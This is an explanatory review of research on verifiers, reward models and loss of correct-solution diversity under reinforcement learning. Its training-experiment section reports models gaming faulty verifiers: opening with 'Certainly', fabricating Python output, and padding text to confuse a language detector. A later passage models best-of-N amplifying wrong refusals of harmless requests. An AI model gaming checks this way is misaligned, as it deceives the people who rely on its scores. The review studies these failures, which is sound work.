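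Suppose the value raters place on a response includes the natural logarithm of its probability under the base model, multiplied by an illustrative weight of 0.5. If two responses are otherwise equally good but one is ten times as probable, its value is higher by 0.5 × ln 10, or 1.15. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would then prefer it 76% of the time, and best-of-N would always pick it, as in the earlier example with five raters.

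This is the closest evidence to a general bias against unusual correct outputs, but responses matched on correctness can still differ in other ways. More probable text may also be clearer, and a rater who finds the x route easier to follow than the k route has a reason to prefer it, particularly if the purpose is to teach someone algebra. To separate familiarity from clarity, a researcher would have to match the responses on clarity as well as correctness.

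Process reward models (PRMs) also respond to wording. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model with a PRM's scores as its reward, then rephrased its responses, which removed 43% of the gain in reward. For instance, if training had raised the average score from 0.50 to 0.80, rephrasing would have lowered it to about 0.67.

If the rephrased versions kept the same reasoning, a large part of the gain came from wording that the PRM scored highly. A correct solution worded differently could then score lower than one in that style. The effect may be smaller for ordinary solutions, because training had pushed these responses towards high-scoring wording. Rephrasing also leaves the method unchanged, so the experiment doesn't test how the PRM would score a different valid argument.

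### Many judges accept too much

Gupta and Joshi conclude that language models acting as judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers rather than rejecting correct ones, although AceMath-7B-RM is an exception among learned scorers. The table combines figures from their survey with those of El Mansouri and colleagues.

| Scorer and task | Correct items rejected | Wrong items accepted |
|---|---|---|
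| Rule-based checker, competition mathematics | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model as verifier, same problems | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, school arithmetic | 39.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data, school arithmetic | 32.4% | 21.6% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, programming | 23.3% | 53% |
| Weak judge with a list of criteria, medicine | 6.8% | 10.3% |
| Weak judge with a list of criteria, science | 4.4% | 19.8% |

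The last two rows measure disagreement with a panel of stronger models, so "correct" there means only that the panel accepted the answer. The results in the reward-model rows depend on using zero as the cutoff. In the two competition-mathematics rows, the language model mostly erred by accepting wrong answers, but it also rejected more correct answers than the rule-based checker did, so a scorer that is too lenient overall can still remove valid outputs.

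Verifiers are most lenient with strong generators. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The stronger models made fewer obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, and their wrong solutions followed consistently from an early mistake. Most verifiers also accepted more than 70% of correct solutions, and this share approached 100% for the strongest generators.

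A filter that accepts nearly everything removes few unusual solutions. If the system then picks an accepted candidate at random, unusual solutions keep their share among the correct ones. But if the system ranks candidates by score, an unusual solution can be accepted and still lose to a higher-scoring candidate, and an audit of yes-or-no verdicts would not count that loss.

Many false rejections come from broken verifiers. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests verification programs that language models write for AI agents' tasks. Some of these programs rejected every test case for their task, right or wrong, and they accounted for 87.9% to 96.0% of each model's false rejections. In a separate batch of 222 programs, about a third rejected every test case.

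A program that rejects every correct answer has no bias against unusual ones, and a developer can detect the fault by testing it on a few answers known to be correct. Only the remaining 4% to 12% of false rejections come from programs that accept some correct answers and reject others, and so could be treating unusual answers differently. An average false-negative rate combines both kinds of false rejection.

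### The missing comparison

None of these audits compares how often a scorer rejects correct answers that use common methods with how often it rejects correct answers that use uncommon ones, and Gupta and Joshi report no such comparison in the studies they survey. The results show that checkers reject unfamiliar notation, that verifiers struggle with hard problems, and that wording affects learned scores. Any of these effects could lead a scorer to reject unusual methods more often, but the audits do not establish that this happens.

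A suitable experiment would compare different correct solutions to the same problem, so that the problem's difficulty couldn't explain the result. For the fraction problem, a researcher could collect solutions by the x and k routes, have people check every step, and match the two groups for length and the form of the final answer. The comparison should include scores as well as rejections, because best-of-N can discard a solution that the scorer would accept if it judged that solution alone.

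About 200 solutions of each kind would usually be enough to detect a fall in acceptance from 90% to 80%. Because the generator takes the k route in only 3% of attempts, collecting 200 such solutions would require nearly 6,700 samples, though people could write them instead. Results from one problem would be weak evidence about other methods, so the experiment would need many problems, each with at least two known solutions. The researcher could also rephrase each solution several times. If the k route still scored lower across all the wordings, the cause would more likely be its method than its style.

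## Training experiments: what models stop producing

The most direct way to find out what a faulty verifier does to a model is to plant an error in a verifier and train the model on its verdicts. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) did this with arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. It trained two main models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, and used a correct verifier to track their real accuracy.

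### A valid format disappears

In one run, the verifier rejected every correct answer that contained the LaTeX code for starting a displayed formula. Models trained with a correct verifier used that code more than any other formatting. The models in this run first stopped using it and then learned the arithmetic as usual. The table gives the share of 500 new sums that each model solved after training.

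| Verifier used in training | Qwen, 1 attempt | Qwen, 16 attempts | OLMo, 1 attempt | OLMo, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85.6% | 91.0% | 93.5% | 96.2% |
| Rejects answers with displayed formulas | 85.2% | 88.8% | 93.0% | 95.2% |
| Rejects answers without displayed formulas | 85.1% | 90.2% | 84.6% | 90.0% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 89.4% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
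| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 90.0% | 54.3% | 82.6% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 21.2% |

The second row is almost the same as the first. A developer who watched only the accuracy curve would see accuracy improve slowly at first and end at a good level, with no sign that the model had stopped using a valid answer format. Checking the verifier against the finished model's outputs wouldn't help much either, because those outputs no longer contain the format that the verifier wrongly rejects.

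If training can remove the most common format with so little visible effect, it could presumably remove a rare one too. But the models could easily write the same steps in another format, so losing this one did not lower their accuracy. If a verifier rejected a method that some problems required, accuracy on those problems should fall.

Wrongly rejecting correct answers sometimes does more harm. When the verifier required displayed formulas instead of forbidding them, OLMo finished nine points below its clean run. Egashira and colleagues say false negatives mostly delay training, which fits Qwen better than OLMo, at least over the 500 steps they ran.

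Verifiers that wrongly accepted answers did much more damage. When "Certainly" earned a reward, the models learned to open with it and carried on with mostly sound arithmetic. Soon nearly every answer was rewarded, right or wrong, so the models had little left to learn from. When "python" earned a reward, they wrote something resembling code and made up its output.

Across repeats of this experiment with 51 three-word phrases, the outcome depended on how often the starting model used the phrase and on whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average. "Reason step by" and "Let me verify" both tended to appear in worse answers. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of outputs, and rewarding it produced a model that repeated the prompt and got 2% of sums right. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9%, and the model rewarded for using it reached 89% accuracy without using the phrase.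 A behaviour can therefore fade even when the verifier accepts it every time, if it is uncommon and tends to accompany wrong answers.

The most extreme verifier rejected any response that a language-detection program classed as English. At first it rejected nearly every correct answer. Qwen then began answering in Chinese, and OLMo began padding its responses with repeated English words that confused the detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. These changes were possible only because the verifier accepted some correct answers. If a verifier rejects every answer in a subject, the model gets no useful signal there.

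### Rare proofs fade under a correct checker

Formal theorem proving shows what happens when the verifier doesn't reject correct answers. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. They used GRPO on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. The trained model proved many more held-out theorems than the starting model when both had up to 16 attempts per theorem, but fewer when both had several hundred.

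To find out why, He and colleagues ranked the sampled proofs for each of the first 800 training problems by their probability under the starting model. They then checked which correct proofs had become more probable by the end of training. The most likely proofs often had, but the least likely almost never had. They call this rank bias, and they reproduced it in a small simulation with 128 possible actions.

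This result helps distinguish between the theoretical explanations. All the rare proofs in the comparison had been sampled and had earned the full reward, so the groups hadn't missed them. The GRPO objective doesn't favour likely proofs, and He and colleagues suspect the optimiser is the cause. That agrees with the calculation in which ordinary gradient steps help common solutions more than rare ones.

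"Rare" here means that the exact text was improbable. A long proof has a lower probability than a short one with the same idea, so some of the rarest proofs may have been ordinary arguments written out at length. The number of distinct proofs also fell during ordinary training, but He and colleagues didn't sort them by method.

### The loss spreads to unsolved problems

In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) compared training a model to repeatedly sampling from the original model. They counted every problem solved at any point during training and gave the original model the same number of attempts at the same problems. Training had solved more problems early on, but fewer by the end.

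This seems odd at first because GRPO provides no training signal on a problem when every attempt at it is wrong. If training on one problem had no effect on others, the model would keep attempting unsolved problems as it did before.

Song and colleagues found that the trained model produced fewer distinct final answers than the original model did on problems it wasn't solving. It had learned to concentrate on a few answers to the problems where it was succeeding, and this carried over to the rest. Training on some questions can therefore make a correct answer to another question disappear before anyone has sampled it.

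Counting different final answers suits this purpose, since a model that tries fewer answers to an unsolved problem has fewer chances of finding the right one. But it can't detect lost methods. For example, the x and k routes through the fraction problem both end in 14, so they would count as one answer.

### Do base models overtake trained ones?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the argument over what training removes from models in April 2025. It compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and passed them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the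 problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but shrinks the set of problems it can solve at all.

A model with 128 attempts can reach the right answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to school arithmetic problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems and the trained model for 4 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case. These samples are small, but they don't suggest that the base model relied more on guessing.

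Sampling temperature is a less obvious complication. A lower temperature makes a model stick more closely to its most probable words. Yue and colleagues' main comparison used 0.6 for both models, although a trained model already concentrates on fewer outputs and might need a higher setting to show the same variety. On Egashira and colleagues' sums, the base Qwen model solved 86.2% within 16 attempts at a temperature of 1 and 93.8% at 0.6. The cleanly trained model solved 91.0%, which is more than the base model at the higher temperature but less than it at the lower one. OLMo's coverage rose with training from 81.0% at best to 96.2%, so training doesn't always reduce coverage, at least over 16 attempts at a simple task.

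In June 2026, Chen and colleagues responded to Yue and colleagues, arguing that coverage falls because of overtraining and that the fall doesn't prove the model learned nothing new. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, average accuracy on two hard benchmarks went from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage over 256 attempts dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the 20th pass, the share of training spent on problems the model already solved in at least seven of eight attempts had risen from 16.0% to 64.3%.

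Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early in training, but as training continued, a larger number that it had solved were no longer solved. Chance accounts for some of this change. If a model's success rate on a problem stays at 0.3%, it will produce no correct answer in 256 attempts about 46% of the time, so the problem could seem to be gained or lost even if the model hadn't changed.

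The results of another experiment are harder to attribute to chance. Chen and colleagues trained separate models, each only on problems with a particular success rate. Training on problems with no correct answer in eight attempts raised coverage above the base model's on both benchmarks tested. Training on problems with more successes could lower coverage, and the drop grew as the success rate rose. This is good evidence that continuing to train on problems the model already solves causes much of the loss.

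If a model learns to solve a problem after training on groups of sampled answers that were all wrong, this is weaker evidence of new reasoning ability than it may appear. Such a group contains no correct answer to reinforce, so training can only make the sampled mistakes less likely. The model may then find solutions that the base model could already have written, though very rarely. Studies still disagree about whether training creates new abilities, but those on both sides find that some correct solutions become harder to sample even though the checker would accept them.

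Coverage also understates the loss of methods, since the k route could vanish from the fraction problem while coverage stayed at 100%.

### Losing problems while the average rises

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) studied training without an answer key. The model answers each problem 64 times, and the most common answer counts as correct, so a correct answer in the minority is marked wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite the study as a case of hidden loss, in which 21.6% of problems were lost and 0.7% newly learned while average accuracy held steady or rose.

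Lin and colleagues counted a problem as "degraded" if its initial accuracy was at least 50% and fell by more than 20 points. "Lost" would be too strong a word, because a problem that went from 70% to 45% would qualify, even though eight attempts would still include a correct answer 99% of the time. They counted a problem as "learned" only if its accuracy rose from under 15% to at least 50%. This demanding requirement accounts for some of the imbalance between the two counts.

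The pooled figure also combines models with very different results. On MATH-500, 53.8% of problems degraded for Llama-3.2-3B, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and only 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. The Llama result is hard to reconcile with the model's reported accuracy, which rose from 43.9% to 52.1% even though only 2.8% of problems counted as stably right at the end. Perhaps the accuracy figure comes from a better checkpoint than the problem counts.

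These rates shouldn't be applied to training with an independent answer checker. Under majority voting, a wrong answer that becomes the most common earns the reward and becomes more frequent, while the correct answer is penalised until it stops appearing. A checker with the right reference answer doesn't penalise a correct answer for being outnumbered. Problems still need to be tracked individually when a checker is used, as Chen and colleagues' results show for ordinary RLVR.

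Lin and colleagues' remedy reduces the reward for unstable votes, adds a small reward for minority answers while the vote is still changing, and reduces training once a disputed answer has settled. Together, these changes cut the share of degraded problems for Llama on MATH-500 from 53.8% to 24.0%. But a minority answer needs about a quarter of the votes to receive the small reward, so an answer that appears in 3% of attempts does not receive it.

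### Fixes and their effect on coverage

To correct rank bias, He and colleagues give likely proofs a smaller reward. In a group of 32 proofs, a correct one receives about 0.75 if it is the most probable and about 1 if it is the least probable, while wrong proofs still receive nothing. With this change and two rounds of updates per batch, training favoured rarer correct proofs over common ones. The second round helps because GRPO limits how far each batch can raise an output's probability. Likely proofs reach the limit first, so later updates act on the others.

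The fixed version also had a KL penalty five times as strong. In a separate run, the stronger penalty alone stopped coverage from falling but hardly raised it. In a larger run with the full method, coverage over 128 attempts rose from 83.1% to 88.8% on held-out theorems similar to the training set, but only from 49.2% to 50.6% on miniF2F, a standard theorem-proving benchmark. Gai and colleagues report that the method works on some tasks but fails on mathematical reasoning in ordinary language, where they recommend their own differential smoothing.

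Song and colleagues put the bonus on final answers. An answer that has appeared N times for a problem gets an extra 1/√N, so the bonus shrinks as the answer recurs. With this version, the model solved more training problems but didn't reliably do better on new ones, possibly because the bonus kept leading it back to answers already known to be wrong. A better version subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive for an answer's first three appearances, zero at the fourth and negative after that. Another version penalises repeated answers within a batch.

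Both improved versions beat ordinary training at nearly every number of attempts from 1 to 32, but Song and colleagues did not test the hundreds of attempts at which base models tend to outperform trained ones. Because the bonus depends on the answer, it can help the model solve a problem it had been failing, but it gives the k route no advantage over the x route.

Chen and colleagues' method favours problems where coverage could still improve. A problem with no correct answers in eight attempts gets a weight of 6, one with a single correct answer gets 2.1, and one with four or more gets none. They combine this with a smaller reward for correct answers. Stopping after five passes instead of 20 also recovered part of the lost coverage, but lowered accuracy on MinervaMath by about three points.

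Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, go further and stop rewarding accepted answers. Their method is meant for checks that can show that a solution is wrong but not that it is right, such as a short list of unit tests. Across their benchmarks, between 20% and 78% of the solutions that passed such checks were wrong. The method makes rejected solutions less likely, but this effect weakens once a solution is less likely than it was at the start. It also scales each update by the share of solutions in the group that passed, so a group in which every solution failed has no effect.

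The table compares coverage with these fixes against the starting model and ordinary training. The figures for Xu and colleagues are for Qwen3-4B.

| Fix | Test | Starting model | Ordinary training | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher reward for unlikely proofs (He and colleagues) | 9,600 training theorems, 32 attempts | 80.3% | 81.9% | 84.0% |
| More weight on unsolved problems (Chen and colleagues) | MinervaMath, 256 attempts | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
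| More weight on unsolved problems (Chen and colleagues) | AIME 2025, 256 attempts | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |
| Learning only from rejections (Xu and colleagues) | Average of five benchmarks, 16 attempts | 46.9% | 48.9% | 52.9% |

On MinervaMath, the fix does little more than prevent the damage. The gain on AIME 2025 is larger, but it amounts to three more problems out of 30.

Learning only from rejections avoids favoring one accepted solution over another just because the model happened to sample it. But in the simple gradient model from earlier, probability taken from a rejected solution still goes to common solutions faster than to rare ones.

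The method also depends entirely on the rejections being right. Xu and colleagues treat a failed unit test as certain proof of an error, which holds only if the test doesn't reject valid variations. When the model checked its own mathematics, 3% to 4% of the solutions it rejected were correct. If those were mostly unusual solutions, training would suppress them and nothing would counteract it. The method also improved results least in mathematics, where ordinary training did slightly better for the larger of the two models.

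Rechecking rejected answers addresses that weakness directly, but its reported benefits are in accuracy, not coverage. Gupta and Joshi report that the small second verifier from *TinyV*, which reviews only the answers that a rule-based checker rejects, raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. Another method sends about a tenth of the rejections to a small verifier, estimates how many were mistaken, and uses that estimate to correct the training updates. In a test with deliberately added false rejections that depended on answer format, it reached 31.2% accuracy, compared with 20.4% without the correction.

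Rejecting answers for their format evidently did far more harm there than in Egashira and colleagues' sums, where the models soon found another way to write the answer. Rechecking can restore the reward for a correct answer in an unexpected form, but rank bias would remain, since the rare proofs in Lean became rarer even though they had earned full reward.

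## Comparing models before and after training: how much of the lost variety was correct

Most chatbots go through several stages of training, and few researchers have the resources to repeat the whole process with one part changed. Many instead compare the base model, which has only learned to continue text, with the finished one. The finished model usually writes less varied text. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) had the base and finished versions of Qwen3-14B each answer 200 questions ten times, then grouped the answers by shared word pairs. The base model's ten answers to a question formed 9.26 groups on average, compared with 3.58 for the finished model.

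*The Alignment Tax* concludes that training suppresses real variety in what the model knows, but many of the base model's extra answers may have been bad. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) found that, on open-ended requests, the base version of Llama-3-8B was about three times as varied as the finished version but scored about a sixth as high on quality. Neither comparison measured how varied the good answers were.

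### Summaries, open questions and programs

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made one of the first systematic comparisons in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They started with a model trained to imitate example summaries (supervised fine-tuning), then trained it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model of human preferences provides the reward. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts.

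RLHF made summaries of the same post much more alike in wording, and also more alike in meaning as measured by sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. It didn't meaningfully change a measure of how often the summaries contradicted or implied one another. GPT-4 rated the RLHF summaries more highly, and Kirk and colleagues didn't measure variety among the good summaries alone, so much of what disappeared may have been poor.

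Their results also suggest that the reward model wasn't the only cause of the lost variety. When they used the same reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries for each post, summaries of different posts were at least as varied in wording and meaning as before selection, while RLHF made them slightly less varied. They didn't report this comparison for summaries of the same post, which would be more relevant to unusual outputs. Raising the KL penalty should have preserved variety but reduced it further, which suggests that the training runs didn't reach the theoretical optimum.

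In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue that most of the apparent loss of variety comes from removing bad answers and merging good ones. They asked Llama 2 and its chat version open-ended questions, then had GPT-4 rate how fully a chat answer covered the content of each base answer. Base answers whose content was missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful. On controversial questions, chat answers were about eleven times as long as base answers and more often gave both sides, while the base model usually picked one.

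Merging can preserve a viewpoint or a suggestion, although Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* that models averaged only 0.35 to 0.41 out of 1 for covering people's viewpoints. Merging is less likely to preserve a method, because a solution to the fraction problem that uses x would not normally mention 2k/5k. Lake and colleagues' conclusion also depends on how GPT-4 rates helpfulness. If GPT-4 rates good but unusual answers too low, losing them looks like removing bad answers.

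Some of the variety disappears without any training. Lake and colleagues added three example questions and answers to the base model's prompt and measured the overlap in vocabulary between its answers. On controversial questions, the overlap was 0.17 without the examples, 0.23 with them, and 0.36 for the chat model. On a more general set of questions, it was 0.11, 0.24 and 0.34. The examples accounted for about a third of the increase on the controversial questions and just over half on the general set, perhaps because they led the base model to write less irrelevant text.

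In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) showed how both sides could be right. They asked models to write any program that accepts a given kind of input, then compared what the programs did. Among programs that ran without errors, those from models trained on preferences were less varied. But these models wrote so many more working programs that useful variety rose overall. For example, if 10 of a base model's 100 programs work and all do different things, while 60 of the trained model's 100 work but do only 20 different things, the trained model offers twice as many distinct, useful programs. Those 20 may not include all of the base model's 10.

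### Variety among correct outputs

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Each version wrote 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, mathematics and programming. The main measure of variety was the average distance between the sentence embeddings of pairs of outputs.

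Karouzos and colleagues calculated this distance for six tasks with automatic checks, once for all outputs and once for correct outputs only. If variety falls among all outputs but not among the correct ones, training has only removed mistakes, whereas a fall in both means the correct outputs have become more alike.

Suppose a base model solves the fraction problem by the x route in 40% of attempts and by the k route in 10%, and makes a different mistake in each remaining attempt. If variety is the chance that two random outputs differ in route or mistake, it is 83% among all outputs and 32% among correct ones. If training removes the mistakes and keeps the two routes at four to one, both figures become 32%, so the entire loss comes from removing mistakes. If training also removes the k route, both figures fall to 0, a drop of 83 points among all outputs and 32 among correct ones. The drop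 among correct outputs is then 39% as large as the drop among all outputs.

That percentage can be low even when a model has lost all its correct variety. It is only 39% in the example because the base model's mistakes were so varied. The table therefore also shows how much variety fell among correct outputs. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's data for the base model and the two fully trained models.

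| Task | Share of loss persisting among correct outputs, as stated | Same share, recalculated | Fall in variety among correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4% | 91–95% | 44–53% |
| Three mathematics sets | 57–64% | 60–71% | 37–63% |
| MBPP (programming) | 38% | 62–65% | 67–70% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Under 10% | About 10% | About 26% |

The HumanEval recalculation uses only one of the two trained models. For MBPP, the stated 38% is probably the share of the loss that came from removing mistakes, since 62% to 65% of the loss in the data persists among correct outputs. The smaller differences on the other tasks may come from averaging over more versions of the model.

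On most of these tasks, then, correct outputs became much more alike, and removing mistakes explains only part of the lost variety. The HumanEval result is less reliable. One table lists the base model's accuracy as 18% per attempt, while another shows it solving only 14% of the problems in 16 attempts. These figures can't both be right, because average accuracy can't exceed the share of problems solved at least once. By either figure, the base model wrote few correct programs, so it had little correct variety to lose.

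The result also depends on what counts as correct. IFEval checks whether a response obeys instructions such as a length limit, so a rambling answer of the right length passes. Some of the lost variety among "correct" IFEval responses may therefore have been poor writing. This could partly explain why so much of the loss on this task persists after filtering.

### Which stage removed the variety

Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety after each training stage. Olmo 3 Think models write out their reasoning before answering, while Olmo 3 Instruct models answer directly. Both lines went through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and then RLVR. DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the one labelled as better. RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

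| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks. Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss in both lines, even though no scorer rates the model's outputs during this stage. Reinforcement learning changed variety little on average. This is good evidence that scorers did not cause all of the collapse.

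Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the training examples caused much of the loss in the Think line, since only two other models had written its 2.3 million training responses. The Instruct examples came from more sources, but Instruct training began with the fine-tuned Think model, so the Instruct figure of −38 combines the earlier 62% loss with a partial recovery. The broader examples or the additional round of training may explain the recovery.

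Scorers could also have affected supervised fine-tuning through the examples. Developers often filter such data, and Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned on a filtered set of Reddit summaries. One of the two models that wrote the Think examples, DeepSeek-R1, was trained with reinforcement learning. If it had stopped using certain methods, its examples would lack them too, and imitation would look like the cause of the loss in a stage-by-stage comparison. DPO depends on scorers more directly, because GPT models judged some of the Instruct line's response pairs. Comparing the stages shows when variety fell, but not whether the choice of examples, a filter or the training algorithm removed a particular output.

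*Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also finds that supervised and reward-based training affect different kinds of variety, in next-token predictions and in whole outputs. Averages over tasks can hide large changes. On GSM8K, DPO increased the Instruct line's variety by 21% of the base level, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%.

Most of the RL-Zero models barely improved, which makes their result weaker evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety. On GSM8K, their accuracy ranged from 49.8% to 61.0%, compared with 56.0% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. One longer run on programming, however, raised HumanEval accuracy from 1.6% to 66.5%. In that run, variety among all outputs rose slightly, from 0.411 to 0.439, but variety among correct outputs fell from 0.123 to 0.071. The starting figure for correct outputs is uncertain,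 for the reasons above, but the run shows that total variety can rise while correct solutions become more alike.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the Think models gave such similar answers because they reasoned first. With the written reasoning suppressed, variety didn't recover in mathematics or programming. On Reddit summaries, it doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, although quality fell sharply. The Reddit result doesn't support the paper's conclusion that variety didn't recover on any task.

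The main comparison measured variety after the reasoning text was removed, so it would miss the k route if a Think model tried that route in its reasoning but wrote its answer using x.

### Different methods or different wording

The choice of measure can change the result considerably. Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of correct programs, ignoring details such as variable names. By this measure, variety on MBPP fell by 25% to 36%, about half the drop measured with sentence embeddings. On HumanEval, it didn't fall for the final Instruct model.

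Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, tested whether measures of variety detect different approaches to mathematics problems. They asked people with engineering-related degrees whether pairs of correct solutions used the same approach. Two people judged each of the 80 pairs and agreed on 80% of them. Measures based on word overlap and sentence embeddings often gave different results from the human judgements.

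Small changes of notation, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, were enough to make solutions with the same approach look further apart than solutions with different approaches. Correct solutions also often restate the problem and present the answer in the same way, which can hide a difference in method. An x solution and a k solution to the fraction problem could therefore look more alike than two wordings of the x solution.

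Lee and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 group correct solutions by approach, and it agreed with the human labels on 85% of the pairs. They used these groups to estimate the average number of approaches among 16 correct solutions to a problem. On the fraction problem, where x-route solutions outnumber k-route solutions 80 to 3, that average is 1.45. It would be 1.15 if the k route fell to 1% of correct solutions.

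After ordinary GRPO training, this number fell from 2.30 to 1.79 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 1.96 to 1.76 for Qwen2.5-7B. Removing mistakes can't explain the fall, because the count uses 16 solutions each time, all of them correct. The reward depended on the final answer and not on the method, so a biased scorer isn't needed to explain the fall either. The result resembles the rank bias that He and colleagues found in Lean proofs, but this count compares approaches instead of exact texts.

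The test covered 150 problems. Each had at least three workable approaches, and even the untrained 3B model could solve each one often enough to produce 16 correct solutions. The loss could be larger or smaller on harder problems. The averages also don't show which approaches disappeared, and a trained model may have gained one approach while losing two others. An approach missing from 16 solutions may still appear among 1,000.

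Rewarding variety in the text didn't preserve variety in the approaches. Lee and colleagues tested a method called DIVER, one version of which rewards differences in wording. The 3B model trained with this version kept its textual variety but used only 1.52 approaches, fewer than after ordinary GRPO. As training continued, 80.6% of the increase in textual variety came from greater differences between solutions that used the same approach.

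The researchers also tried rewarding different approaches directly. During training, a smaller language model grouped the correct solutions by approach, and solutions in smaller groups received a larger bonus. After training, the smaller model counted 1.66 to 1.79 approaches, but GPT-5.2, which played no part in the training, counted only 1.43 to 1.50. The trained model had apparently learned to write solutions that mainly the smaller model classified as different.

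Losing approaches can also lower accuracy. Lee and colleagues compared equal-sized sets of candidate solutions from three models and found that sets with more approaches gave better results with best-of-N, majority voting and pass@k. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned a model to look for several approaches. Its accuracy improved mainly on problems it could already solve with the alternative approaches.

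## Refusals, admissions of ignorance and clarifying questions

Most users lose nothing when pruning removes the k route to the fraction problem, because the x route also ends in 14. But when the right response is to decline a request, admit ignorance or ask what the user meant, every direct answer is wrong, so none can replace it. A scorer that rates responses by how well they answer the question will rank the right response last.

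If a generator refuses with probability p and the scorer ranks refusals below everything else, best-of-N returns a refusal only when all N samples are refusals, which has probability p^N. A generator that refuses 5% of the time returns a refusal in 0.25% of runs at N = 2. One that refuses 95% of the time, perhaps because the request is plainly dangerous, returns a refusal in only about 4% of runs at N = 64, so selection can remove even the generator's most common response.

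The opposite bias has an equally strong effect. If the scorer ranks refusals first, best-of-N returns a refusal whenever the pool contains one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a single sample is a refusal. If a generator wrongly refuses a harmless request in 5% of samples, best-of-N would refuse it in 96% of runs at N = 64.

### Grading rules that reward guessing

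Many scorers have no way to mark an abstention as right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess never scores below an abstention, and it scores higher on average if it has any chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

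p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is 0 when p = t and negative when p < t, so abstaining is best then. At t = 0.75 the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake). An answer with a 60% chance of being right then scores −0.6 on average, and one with an 80% chance scores +0.2.

Requests for clarification also get no credit under right-or-wrong grading. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the example of an owner who asks how much of a drug to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. A good response is to ask what the dog weighs. A response that assumes 10 kg and recommends 50 mg looks more complete, and the benefit of asking appears only in the next turn, which is not graded when each response is scored on its own. A scorer may also favour one reading of an ambiguous request, so that the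 system never asks which one the user meant.

### Abstention after training on right answers

Suppose a model attempts a hard question eight times, guessing correctly once, guessing wrongly six times and answering "I don't know" once. If only correct answers earn a reward, GRPO gives the correct guess an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other responses −0.38. Training therefore penalizes "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer, while the seven guesses have a positive total advantage. In the *TruthRL* (2025) experiments, training with a binary reward quickly reduced abstention to nearly zero.

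Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition problems and tested them on problems with no determinate answer. The researchers prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. On 600 unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply 30% of the time before training and 8% after. The other three models gave it 0% or 1% of the time after training.

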